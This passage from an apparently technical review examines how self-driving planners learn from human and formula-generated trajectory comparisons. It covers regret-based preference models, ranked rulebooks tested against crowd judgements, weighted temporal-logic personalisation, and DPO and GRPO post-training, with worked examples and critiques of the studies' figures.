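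Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit, which would let engineers draw on values that governments already use. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, which it uses to value reductions in small risks of death, at $11.6 million. If a completed trip were worth $10, one death would offset the value of about 1.16 million trips, leaving aside all other costs. The result still depends on what people will pay to avoid small risks, but driving researchers don't have to ask them again. Stating the values in money also lets others see and dispute the judgement.

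### What people judge in a short clip

Even without gambles, a program can misunderstand a comparison. The answer model in the earlier driving studies assumes that people add up the reward inside each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this sum the partial return, and they propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the driving falls short of the best decisions available. When the car's actions have predictable results,

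regret = V(start) − (reward inside the clip + V(end))

V is the most reward a car could collect from that moment on. Regret here describes how people answer questions. Maximum-regret querying, discussed earlier, uses a related quantity to choose which questions to ask.

Their illustration has two cars near a brick wall. One speeds towards it, and the clip stops just before the crash. The other is already about to hit the wall and escapes with a scrape. Let a safe car's future be worth 10, an unavoidable crash −90 and the scrape −5:

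| Clip | V(start) | Reward inside the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 10 | 0 | −90 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | 5 | −5 | 10 | 0 |

If people add up rewards, they should choose the car heading for the wall more than 99% of the time, because nothing bad has happened yet. If they judge by regret, they should almost always choose the other car, as most people presumably would.

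In the driving studies, both trajectories started from the same scene, so V(start) cancels, and the models agree if both clips run to the end of the drive. They differ when a clip ends before a situation is resolved. For example, someone might reject a trajectory because the car is about to run out of room, although it hasn't touched anything. A program that assumes summed reward must attribute the rejection to something within the clip, and may infer that the person dislikes speed.

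To see which model better fits people's actual answers, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a small amount. Their data contain 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, which they took as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention. The same rule might have excluded the participants in the 2018 batch study who accepted collisions.

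The regret model predicted the answers modestly better than the summed-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically gave the chosen answer a probability of about 57%, the summed-reward model 54% and the coin toss 50%. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal routes more often, while both models did well with much larger sets. The researchers had collected a second round of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than moving at random without them.

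This supports the idea that people look beyond the end of a clip, but moving a van on a grid is very different from driving in traffic. The researchers had also told the players how much everything in the game was worth. Regret is harder to compute than summed reward, since the program has to estimate the best possible future under every reward it considers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives simplicity as one reason summed reward remains attractive, and examines the reverse approach, which is to influence people to answer the way the program assumes.

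#### The cost of assuming the wrong model

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes summed reward. For each step, the program then learns

reward + V(next state) − V(current state)

This is the safe form of shaping from earlier, with V in place of Φ and no discounting. The best driving therefore stays the same in the situations that people saw. But V depends on the traffic. Being in the left lane has a low V when a lorry is coming and a high V when the road is clear, so a number the program learned in one case can be wrong in the other.

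Summed reward has another weakness, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues encountered in their own experiments. Adding the same constant to the reward at every time step doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, because both totals change by the same amount. But complete drives differ in length, so the constant can change which one scores higher. If a successful drive takes 1,000 steps and earns 10, while a crash after 500 steps earns −90, subtracting 0.2 from every step brings both totals to −190. Subtracting any more makes the crash score higher, because it ends the drive sooner. Adding a positive constant can instead make never arriving score higher than arriving.

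A planner that only compares four-second trajectories wouldn't be affected, since they all have the same number of steps, but a program that learns from whole drives could be. The simulator's heading feature is close to such a constant for any car that follows the road.

If people judge decisions, the program could also learn about risk from their comparisons. For example, a car might overtake on a blind bend and meet nobody. Its summed reward is high because it saved time and hit nothing. Someone judging the decision would still reject it, and the version of regret that averages over possible outcomes can represent that judgement. But the person needs a fair idea of how often the manoeuvre would end in a crash, so the problem of small probabilities applies here too.

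### Learned rewards and later practice

Knox and colleagues tested only hand-written rewards, so the failure rates they found don't show how often learned rewards go wrong. They point out that nobody has the true reward for driving to compare a learned one with, and they consider blind trust unacceptable where safety is at stake. Their checks can partly make up for the lack of a true reward, because they work on any reward that assigns a number to a trajectory.

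Later reviews give little sign that practice has improved much. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the publications it covered simply added the terms together. Many used one fixed collision penalty, so a slight bump received the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. None adapted the reward to the driving context, and many left out comfort entirely. The only method the reviewers found for validating a reward was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, which they consider hard to apply. That is fair for the check that looks for every loophole a program might exploit, but the ordering test needs only two totals, which an engineer can calculate before training starts.

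Some newer rewards are simpler. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes planners rewarded mainly for completing the route, which made it easier to train them on large amounts of simulated driving. This removes much of the reward shaping, but a reward for route completion alone would still give half the full reward to a car that crashes halfway and none to a car that stays parked. It needs a collision penalty large enough to rank the parked car higher.

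The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still follows some older practices. It adds up progress, speed, a penalty for leaving the lane centre and a final bonus or penalty. The lane penalty is shaping, and the speed and progress terms largely reward the same thing twice. Whether the reward passes the ordering test depends on the weights. If the lane penalty is zero, a crash halfway along a 1 km route scores higher than parking unless the crash penalty exceeds the reward for 500 metres of progress plus the speed reward collected before the crash.

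Learned rewards have become more common in training end-to-end planners, but the labels they are trained on don't always come from people. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes IRL-VLA, which trains a reward model on labels based on EPDMS and then uses it to train the planner. Such a model has no information about acceptable risk beyond what the engineers put into EPDMS.

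## Ranked driving rules checked against human judgements

In a weighted sum of objectives, a large enough gain on the other objectives can outweigh a collision, whoever supplies the weights. Engineers can avoid this by ranking the objectives. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy did so with a rulebook, a set of driving rules with an order of priority.

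Each rule scores how badly a trajectory breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if and only if, for every rule that x breaks more badly, there is a higher-priority rule that x breaks less badly.

Censi and colleagues assume that a car may have to break any of its rules, so they care about how each rule measures a violation. If a speed rule gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that is already over the limit gets the same score whether or not it slows down. They suggest measuring speeding by the time spent over the limit, and collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. With measures like these, a planner can pick the least bad trajectory, which it can't do with EPDMS once every candidate scores 0.

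Two rules may also have equal priority, and an engineer can then merge them into a weighted sum. Alternatively, the rulebook may leave their order open for a developer to settle later. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats an ordinary weighted sum as the special case in which all rules have equal priority.

### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and the oncoming lane is clear. The higher-ranked rule is to stay at least 1.5 m from cyclists, and its violation is the largest shortfall in metres. The lower-ranked rule is to stay in lane, and its violation is the number of seconds over the line. For comparison, a weighted sum of the two violations adds 4 per metre of shortfall and 1 per second over the line.

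| Situation | Trajectory | Shortfall | Time over the line | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cyclist | Stay in lane | 1 m | 0 s | 4 |
| One cyclist | Cross the line | 0 m | 3 s | 3 |
| A row of cyclists | Stay in lane | 1 m | 0 s | 4 |
| A row of cyclists | Cross the line | 0 m | 6 s | 6 |
| One cyclist, wide lane | Stay in lane | 0.01 m | 0 s | 0.04 |
| One cyclist, wide lane | Cross the line | 0 m | 3 s | 3 |

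With the weighted cost, the car gives a lone cyclist plenty of room but passes a row of cyclists with only half a metre of clearance, because overtaking the row takes longer. The car crosses the line in all three situations when it follows the rulebook. This is better for the row of cyclists, but in the wide lane the car spends three seconds on the wrong side of the line to gain one centimetre of clearance.

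A large enough clearance weight would have the same effect as the ranking. If the car never spends more than 60 seconds over the line and no shortfall is smaller than 1 cm, any weight above 6,000 leads to the same choices.

When the rules are ranked, the thresholds also set the trade-off between them. The lane rule affects the choice only when two trajectories tie on clearance, and in practice they tie only when both keep the full 1.5 m. If the engineer lowered the threshold to 1.4 m, the car in the wide lane would stay in its lane.

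A strict order of rules is harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. If the top rule measures the chance of a collision, staying parked ranks above driving, however small the risk, just as it would with an infinite crash penalty. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to such cases. Computing time has also limited the use of ranked preferences in real-time systems, according to *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025), which proposes a faster approximate method.

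### The Reasonable Crowd

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, tested whether a ranking of rules matches what people think of driving. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, they collected far more comparisons than the earlier simulator studies. They built some of their 92 traffic scenes by hand and selected others from a simulator's output, looking for scenes that forced a trade-off between rules. Each scene has several trajectories for the ego vehicle, 576 in total. The driving is deliberately imperfect. The average trajectory breaks four of the 14 rules, and only about 4% break none.

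Sixty-five people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, watched pairs of 3D videos and picked the more reasonable driving. Each needed over 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and had to pass a test on easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

On 763 of the pairs (45%), more than 90% of the annotators picked the same video. On 180 pairs (11%), the majority was 60% or less. Helou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic answer model from earlier, to turn the answers into one score per trajectory. They then labelled the higher-scoring trajectory in each pair as the better one. The median annotator agreed with these labels 84.1% of the time.

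Experts had written the rulebook without seeing the data. They ranked avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and then staying on the drivable area, with lane keeping near the bottom. The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, often because one trajectory passed too close to a vehicle on the left and the other too close to one on the right. It matched the labels on 78.9% of the remaining pairs. For the undecided pairs, Helou and colleagues added a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests learned from the data.

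They compared this combination with models that learned entirely from the answers, using the same 14 violation scores. All the tests used scenes that the models hadn't trained on:

| Method | All pairs | Majority of 60% or less | Majority above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
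| Ranked rules with a small decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

The second and third rows show results for weighing the rules and for ranking them. The overall difference is 0.7 points, but each figure varied by more than 2 points between test runs, so neither method is clearly better at predicting people's choices. That is a good result for the ranked rules, because experts ranked them without any training data.

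The last column shows that on pairs where people almost all agreed, the ranked rules were wrong about 13% of the time, nearly twice as often as the random forest. Differences of opinion can't explain these roughly 100 errors, which make up about a quarter of the total.

The percentages also count every error equally, however serious it is. In one pair of videos, the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian in the first and a vehicle in the second. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle, and so did the rulebook, because of its top rule. The random forest and the logistic regression both favoured hitting the pedestrian, although about 14% of the pairs in the data involved collisions. Some of those labels may be unreliable, because the videos didn't always show clearly whether the cars had touched. The same problem may have misled people in the 2018 batch study.

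### Where people rejected the ranking

Helou and colleagues examined the disagreements and found several kinds of fault. In one pair of trajectories, the ego vehicle changes lanes in one of them to keep its distance from a pedestrian who isn't on the road. The rulebook favoured the lane change, but all 14 annotators preferred the car that stayed in its lane. The researchers concluded that the clearance threshold was probably too strict.

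In another pair, one car passes far too close to a vehicle on its right, while the other strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rule about staying on the correct side ranks higher, so the rulebook rated the second car worse, but all 14 annotators preferred it. Helou and colleagues suggest using data to learn how small a violation of a higher-ranked rule must be for the car to ignore it. The comparisons also revealed missing rules, including one about giving way to pedestrians at crossings.

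In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote a new rulebook of 19 rules, sorted into groups so that an engineer can rank the groups instead of every pair of rules. Without the rules for progress and comfort, which the dataset covers poorly, the rulebook matched 80.9% of the labels, or 81.8% after the thresholds were tuned to those labels. That nearly closes the gap with the random forest. They designed the rulebook independently of the data, but Helou and colleagues had published the lessons from the same comparisons five years earlier, and one researcher worked on both papers.

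Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to variation between people, noting that the median annotator matched the labels 84% of the time. A good model can still exceed that figure, because each label pools many answers and so is less affected by any one annotator's mistakes or unusual opinions.

They also tested how much the results depend on a rule's wording. Originally, a car broke the rule about staying on the correct side if any part of it crossed over. When they checked only the car's centre point, 69 preferences changed and accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.9%. Ignoring small violations therefore doesn't automatically improve accuracy. In the centre-point version, a car can have almost half its width on the wrong side without breaking the rule.

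### Learning preferences within the rules

Comparisons can also help choose among trajectories that all obey the rules. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stop sign. Rolling through slowly is illegal, even though some drivers would prefer it, but a car can still adapt to how they like to brake and where they like to stop.

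The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each statement has a margin, which is positive when a trajectory satisfies the statement and negative when it doesn't. If a rule requires a gap of 1.5 m, a gap of 2 m has a margin of 0.5. The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of A's margin and B's margin. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

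Karagulle and colleagues multiply the margins by weights before comparing them. For a rule that requires a gap of at least 1.5 m and a speed below 10 m/s, the score is

r = min(w₁ × (gap − 1.5), w₂ × (10 − speed))

The weights must be positive, so they can never turn a negative margin into a positive one. Any trajectory that satisfies the rule with room to spare therefore scores above any that breaks it. Here are four trajectories, first with equal weights and then with weights of 4 and 1:

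| Trajectory | Gap margin | Speed margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and fast | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closer and slow | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Too close | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Too fast | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

If someone prefers the closer, slower trajectory to the wide, fast one, the program can fit this answer by raising the gap weight to 4, which makes the gap less likely to be the weakest part of a legal trajectory. But the higher weight also makes passing too close score worse than speeding, although it scored better before. An answer about two legal trajectories has therefore reversed the order of two illegal ones that the person was never asked about.

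Eight people each compared 50 pairs of simulated trajectories at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. All the trajectories obeyed the rules. For each person and scenario, the program tried 1,000 random sets of weights, chose one that fitted 35 of the answers well, and used it to predict the other 15. Averaged over ten such splits, its predictions were right 77.0% of the time at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. A standard logistic model was right 75.7% and 88.4% of the time, and a support vector machine 76.7% and 88.7%. With so few people, these results show that the method is competitive with the other two, but not that it predicts preferences better.

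The methods differed more when the researchers paired legal trajectories with illegal ones at the stop sign, using the models for one participant. The two standard models, which had learned only from legal pairs, ranked the legal trajectory higher in 40% and 31% of cases. Adding 50 legal–illegal pairs to their training raised this to 87% and 100%. The temporal-logic method scored 100% both times, but its mathematics guarantees that result. An engineer could get the same 100% from either standard model by checking the rule first and using the model only when both trajectories obey it. A stronger argument for the temporal-logic method is that existing techniques can turn its weighted formula into a controller, though the study didn't test this.

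The stop sign also caused a technical problem because a car can't stop by a margin. Its speed is either zero or not, so every legal trajectory would score 0 and the program couldn't rank them. Karagulle and colleagues replaced the speed condition with a marker worth plus or minus infinity. This lets the program rank legal stops, but a car that never stops scores minus infinity however fast it passes the sign.

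#### Which preferences the weights can express

Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) later examined which rankings the weights can produce, in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. They consider four trajectories that satisfy a two-part rule with margins of (8, ⅛), (2, ½), (½, 2) and (⅛, 8). Of the 24 possible rankings, the paper lists seven that some choice of weights can produce, though working through the formula gives only six. No weights can rank both of the most lopsided trajectories, (8, ⅛) and (⅛, 8), above the other two, so the program could never learn that preference, however many questions the person answered.

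Writing the same rule twice, joined by "or", makes all 24 rankings possible. The doubled rule permits the same driving but has more weights to adjust. Joining the copies with "and" adds as many weights but doesn't help. An engineer who only wants to state what is legal may therefore unknowingly limit which preferences the car can learn.

Other follow-ups make the learning more efficient. In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024) use active querying to reduce the number of questions, because even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replace the random search with one that finds the weights satisfying the most comparisons. They use logarithms to turn the products of weights into sums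 that a standard optimiser can handle. They tested the method on robot navigation and Formula 1 data, so its value for road driving is unknown.

### Wrong rules and disputed priorities

All these guarantees depend on how well the rules are written. The stop-sign formula uses only the car's position and speed, so a trajectory that hits a cyclist before stopping correctly still complies. A rule can also forbid too much. If a rule bans crossing a solid line and a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, any legal trajectory that waits behind the lorry ranks above every trajectory that crosses the line to pass it, even if people prefer passing.

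Under the 2023 method, people's answers can't correct such a rule. The participants saw only legal trajectories, and even if someone had preferred an illegal one, no positive weights could have fit that answer, so the program would have fit as many of the others as it could. Helou and colleagues found faults in their rules because they let people compare trajectories that broke those rules. A sensible compromise would be to keep the guarantee in the car but collect the answers that contradict it, so that an engineer can check whether many people reject the same rule in the same scene.

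The order of the rules is harder to settle with data. In one of Censi and colleagues' tests, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and the ego vehicle can't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault ranked above other collisions, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. With fault ranked first, the planner will choose a much more violent collision that isn't the ego vehicle's fault over even a mild one that is. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices, and that national or global regulations should set priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate.

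Existing law only partly ranks driving rules. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts British and American traffic rules into four levels by how binding they are. But binding rules can differ greatly in importance. In the paper's comparison, "must" applies both to giving way to emergency vehicles and to displaying a number plate.

A single order may not suit every scene either. In one scene that Chang and colleagues describe, several pedestrians walk up close to the ego vehicle. The standard order favoured swerving away to restore the distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, perhaps because the pedestrians had caused the problem. When the researchers chose a separate order for each scene, agreement with the labels rose to 86%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because they had 24 possible orders to choose from and only about 18 comparisons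 per scene, and they seem to have measured agreement on the same comparisons they used to choose the order. A car would also need some way to choose an order for new scenes that nobody had labelled.

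## Preference pairs for training end-to-end planners

In the simulator studies, people's answers set a handful of weights, and a separate planner then searched for the trajectory with the highest weighted sum. An end-to-end planner has millions of parameters, and none of them represents lane keeping or distance from other cars. Engineers first train such a planner to imitate recorded human driving, then use comparisons in a second stage called post-training. The comparisons are usually preference pairs, each made up of a preferred and a rejected trajectory for the same scene.

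Imitation alone treats all deviations from the recording alike. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an emergency stop. A trajectory that ends two metres short of where the human driver stopped gets the same penalty as one that ends two metres beyond it, although the second may hit the car in front. A preference pair made from these two trajectories records which one is worse.

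### From a pair to a change in the planner

One route from comparisons to a better planner goes through a reward model:

1. The planner proposes several trajectories for a scene, and a labeller picks the better of two.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred trajectory the higher number. It uses the logistic answer model from the earlier studies, but has no fixed list of features.
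3. The planner proposes new trajectories, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more probable.
4. A penalty keeps the planner close to its original behaviour, because the reward model is unreliable for trajectories unlike those it learned from.

For step 3, several driving researchers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each trajectory with the others proposed for the same scene. If three trajectories have rewards of −1, −2 and −3, GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. It then raises the probability of the first trajectory and lowers that of the third.

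Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers developed for language models, skips the reward model. Suppose steps 3 and 4 worked perfectly, so that the planner reached the best possible balance between reward and closeness to the original planner. Its probability for any trajectory y in the scene would then be

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the original planner, β sets how strongly the penalty holds the new planner to it, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

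R(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

Z is the same for both trajectories in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains are probabilities that the two planners can compute. Putting the difference into the logistic answer model gives the DPO loss, with w for the preferred trajectory, l for the rejected one and σ for the logistic function:

loss = −log σ( β × [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))] )

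Suppose the original planner gives the preferred trajectory a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0.4 and all others together 0.4. With β = 1, two possible updates compare like this:

| Planner | Preferred | Rejected | All others | Modelled chance of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Update 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
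| Update 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Update 2 has the lowest loss, but it halves the planner's probability of choosing the preferred trajectory. The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall even as the planner shifts probability to trajectories that nobody compared. Driving researchers therefore tend to add a term that keeps the planner close to known good driving. Shang and colleagues keep using their first-stage training loss during DPO, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes CSN, a method that directly rewards a high probability for human-like trajectories.

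DPO also removes the explicit weight on collisions, which engineers could use in the weighted sums to calculate the penalty for a crash. They can still use β·log(π/π_ref) to compare a crash with a stop in the same scene, but they can't compare its values across scenes because the unknown Z differs from scene to scene.

The loss does not depend on who or what chose the preferred trajectory w, so training runs the same way whether the labeller is a passenger, a formula or another neural network. How much the planner learns about human preferences therefore depends on the labeller.

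### Systems that learn from people

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) present TrajHF in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained the planner on recordings of aggressive driving, giving it more reward the closer it came to the recorded trajectory. They describe human feedback as rankings of trajectories, but they used no rankings or pairs in this training.

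Human judgement enters through the choice of recordings. The researchers, several of whom worked at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, started from moments when drivers had taken over from an automated car. They sorted these takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", to learn which kinds of scene reveal driving style. Automatic rules then marked the frames where the decisive action began, and inspectors checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips. For each scene, the planner proposed eight trajectories, and GRPO trained it to favour those closest to the recording.

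Li and colleagues used human comparisons to test the fine-tuned planner. Distance from a recorded trajectory was a poor measure of style, because a planner can overtake a cyclist just as the human driver did and still be some way ahead of the driver's recorded position. Five professional annotators therefore saw pairs of trajectories in 199 clips, without knowing which planner had produced them, and chose the one that better fitted the aggressive style. They judged the fine-tuned planner better than or equal to the original in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a version that continued imitation training on the same clips.

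The 75% is less impressive than it looks because it includes ties, so two identical planners would each score 100%. The annotators found the original planner more aggressive in the other 25% of cases, but the figure doesn't show how often they found the fine-tuned planner more aggressive. The researchers had also picked clips in which the original planner departed clearly from the expected style. The annotators judged how aggressive the driving was, not whether they would want the car to drive that way. In one example, the fine-tuned planner uses the opposite lane to pass people on the road while another vehicle is coming. The tests of the fine-tuned planner measured distance, variety and style, but not collisions.

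The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists *Drive My Way* (2026) among the methods that train on preferences, but *Drive My Way* doesn't use trajectory comparisons either. Wang, Jiang and colleagues had thirty people fill in a questionnaire about their driving and then drive twenty simulated scenarios with a steering wheel and pedals. They trained one network to match each person's questionnaire to their driving. They then trained a planner, again with GRPO, that took a questionnaire as input and was rewarded for driving as that person had.

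The planner also responds to instructions such as "I'm late for work". For these, Wang and colleagues went back to a weighted sum:

R = w_safety × safety + w_efficiency × efficiency + w_comfort × comfort

A language model proposed the weights for each instruction, along with limits such as the shortest acceptable time to collision, and experts revised them. The method automates the first draft of a hand-written reward. The car scored 19% higher on efficiency under aggressive instructions than under conservative ones, but its overall driving score on the benchmark was 4% lower.

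Ten evaluators rated how closely the planner's driving resembled the recorded driving of each of four drivers, with averages between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. An earlier method that adjusts its weights to each driver got between 3.5 and 6.2. This is good evidence that the planner can imitate individuals, including two whose driving it hadn't trained on, but it doesn't show that those individuals would like the result. In the study by Basu and colleagues, many people preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did.

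### Pairs from a hand-written score

DriveDPO does train on pairs, and a formula labels all of them. The planner chooses from a fixed menu of 8,192 trajectories, which Shang and colleagues obtained by grouping recorded human drives. In the first stage, the planner learns a target probability for every trajectory on the menu. Their formula for this target combines the PDMS, the hand-written score from the first version of NAVSIM, with similarity to what the human driver did in that scene. With the weights they chose, it simplifies to

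target ∝ PDMS × exp(−0.1 × distance from the human trajectory)

A trajectory that scores 0.8 at a distance of 1 gets a value of 0.72, which is higher than the 0.67 for a perfect score at a distance of 4. A trajectory with a PDMS of 0 gets a value of 0, however closely it follows the human driver.

In the second stage, the program draws 1,024 trajectories from the planner for each scene. The preferred trajectory is the one with the highest target value. The rejected trajectory is the one closest to the human driver's among those with a PDMS below 0.3. A trajectory can score that low only if it causes a crash, leaves the drivable area or fails the time-to-collision check. The pairs therefore focus on driving that looks human but is unsafe, where imitation is weakest.

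Shang and colleagues tested the parts separately on NAVSIM:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| PDMS only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

DPO added 1.2 points, but only 0.5 when the program simply picked the trajectory with the lowest target value as the rejected one. Most of the improvement over imitation came before the planner trained on any pairs, when it learned the scores directly. The second row also shows that a planner trained only on the PDMS ended up with a lower PDMS than one that also imitated people, because it drove too aggressively and lost points on collisions.

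The same formula labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the 90.0 shows that the planner learned the formula well but can't show that people would prefer its driving. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the PDMS is a predefined composite that misses some risks. They also ran the planner on Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next. It completed 30.6% of routes successfully, against 30.0% for the best older planner in their comparison, but they don't report how it did there without DPO.

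In a case like this, the PDMS and the distance from the human recording determine every preference label, so even a million pairs contain no judgement about driving beyond what went into the formula and the recordings. Training on the pairs is still useful because calculating the PDMS requires the positions of every other vehicle over the next four seconds, while the planner has only cameras, laser scans and its own speed. The training teaches the planner to recognise from those inputs which trajectories would score badly.

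A formula's answers also fit the logistic model poorly. A person may judge the same pair differently on different occasions, but a formula always prefers the same trajectory, and under the model such perfect consistency implies an infinitely large difference in reward. DPO would keep widening the reward gap between the two trajectories throughout training, whether the rejected one hit a pedestrian or a traffic cone. The final size of the gap depends on the other training terms and a fixed stopping point.

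Some rule-based methods also drop the comparison. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the quarter of the planner's trajectories closest to the human driver's and scores them with a formula built from the same PDMS terms. Trajectories scoring above −0.6 are labeled desirable, and those below −1.0 undesirable. The planner learns from each labeled trajectory separately, so it can use a good candidate even when there is no other trajectory to pair it with.

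#### Takeovers by a program

When a person takes over from a self-driving car, what the car was about to do and what the person did instead seem to form a natural preference pair. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs from takeovers, but the expert that takes over is PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reads the exact position of everything in the simulator. Liu and colleagues note that no public takeover data from real cars was available.

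The researchers ran their planner on types of route where it did badly, with PDM-Lite running alongside. PDM-Lite took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering command differed from the planner's by more than 0.2. The researchers discarded takeovers in which PDM-Lite crashed or got stuck, and trained the planner to imitate the rest. They then trained it on preference pairs, in which PDM-Lite's action was paired with the planner's latest prediction, and repeated the cycle.

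For this, Liu and colleagues used SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need the original planner for comparison. SimPO trains the planner to give the preferred option a higher log-probability than the other, adjusted for length, by a fixed margin. They report a driving score on Bench2Drive 12.5% above that of the previous best method. That gain comes from the whole system, which also includes the imitation stage and a new part of the network that controls the pedals and steering directly.

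The collision trigger gives fairly clear labels, but the steering trigger is less reliable. If the planner passes an obstacle on the left and PDM-Lite passes it on the right, their steering commands differ by more than 0.2 and the planner's choice is labelled as rejected, even if both were safe. Human takeovers would have some of the same problem, because a nervous driver may take the wheel from a car that was driving safely, and nobody can check whether the takeover was needed once the manoeuvre is cut short. A human takeover would at least be evidence of what that driver would tolerate.

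### Pairs from a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) can weigh things that no one has written into a score, such as a construction worker who might step into the road. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), most of them at Waymo, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label trajectories for a smaller driving model. The smaller model isn't strictly an end-to-end planner, because it receives the road layout, traffic lights and other vehicles' past movements in processed form.

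For each scene, the driving model produced twelve trajectories. The VLM received camera images from the present and the previous four seconds, a top-down picture of each trajectory, and the car's speed and route. Its instructions had it identify the road type, the important objects, their likely movements and the risks before choosing one trajectory. Xu and colleagues paired that choice with each of the other eleven. All eleven pairs depend on the same choice, so a bad one could make all of them wrong.

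They had 2,037 scenes for training and 479 for testing. Their main measure was the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), Waymo's measure of how close a planned trajectory comes to ones that people rated highly. They also measured average displacement error (ADE), here the distance from the trajectory that people rated highest:

| Training | RFS | ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original driving model | 7.29 | 3.11 |
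| DPO on the VLM's pairs | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation, then DPO on pairs from human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation, then DPO on the VLM's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

Xu and colleagues report that their final model raised the RFS by 11.9%. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from imitating trajectories that people had rated highest, so human judgement did most of the work. The VLM's pairs alone raised the score slightly and made the distance error much worse, perhaps because DPO moved probability to trajectories outside the pairs, as in the worked example. (They also report a 10% reduction in distance error, which starts from a figure of 3.195 m for the original model. Starting from the 3.11 m in this table, the reduction is 7.6%.)

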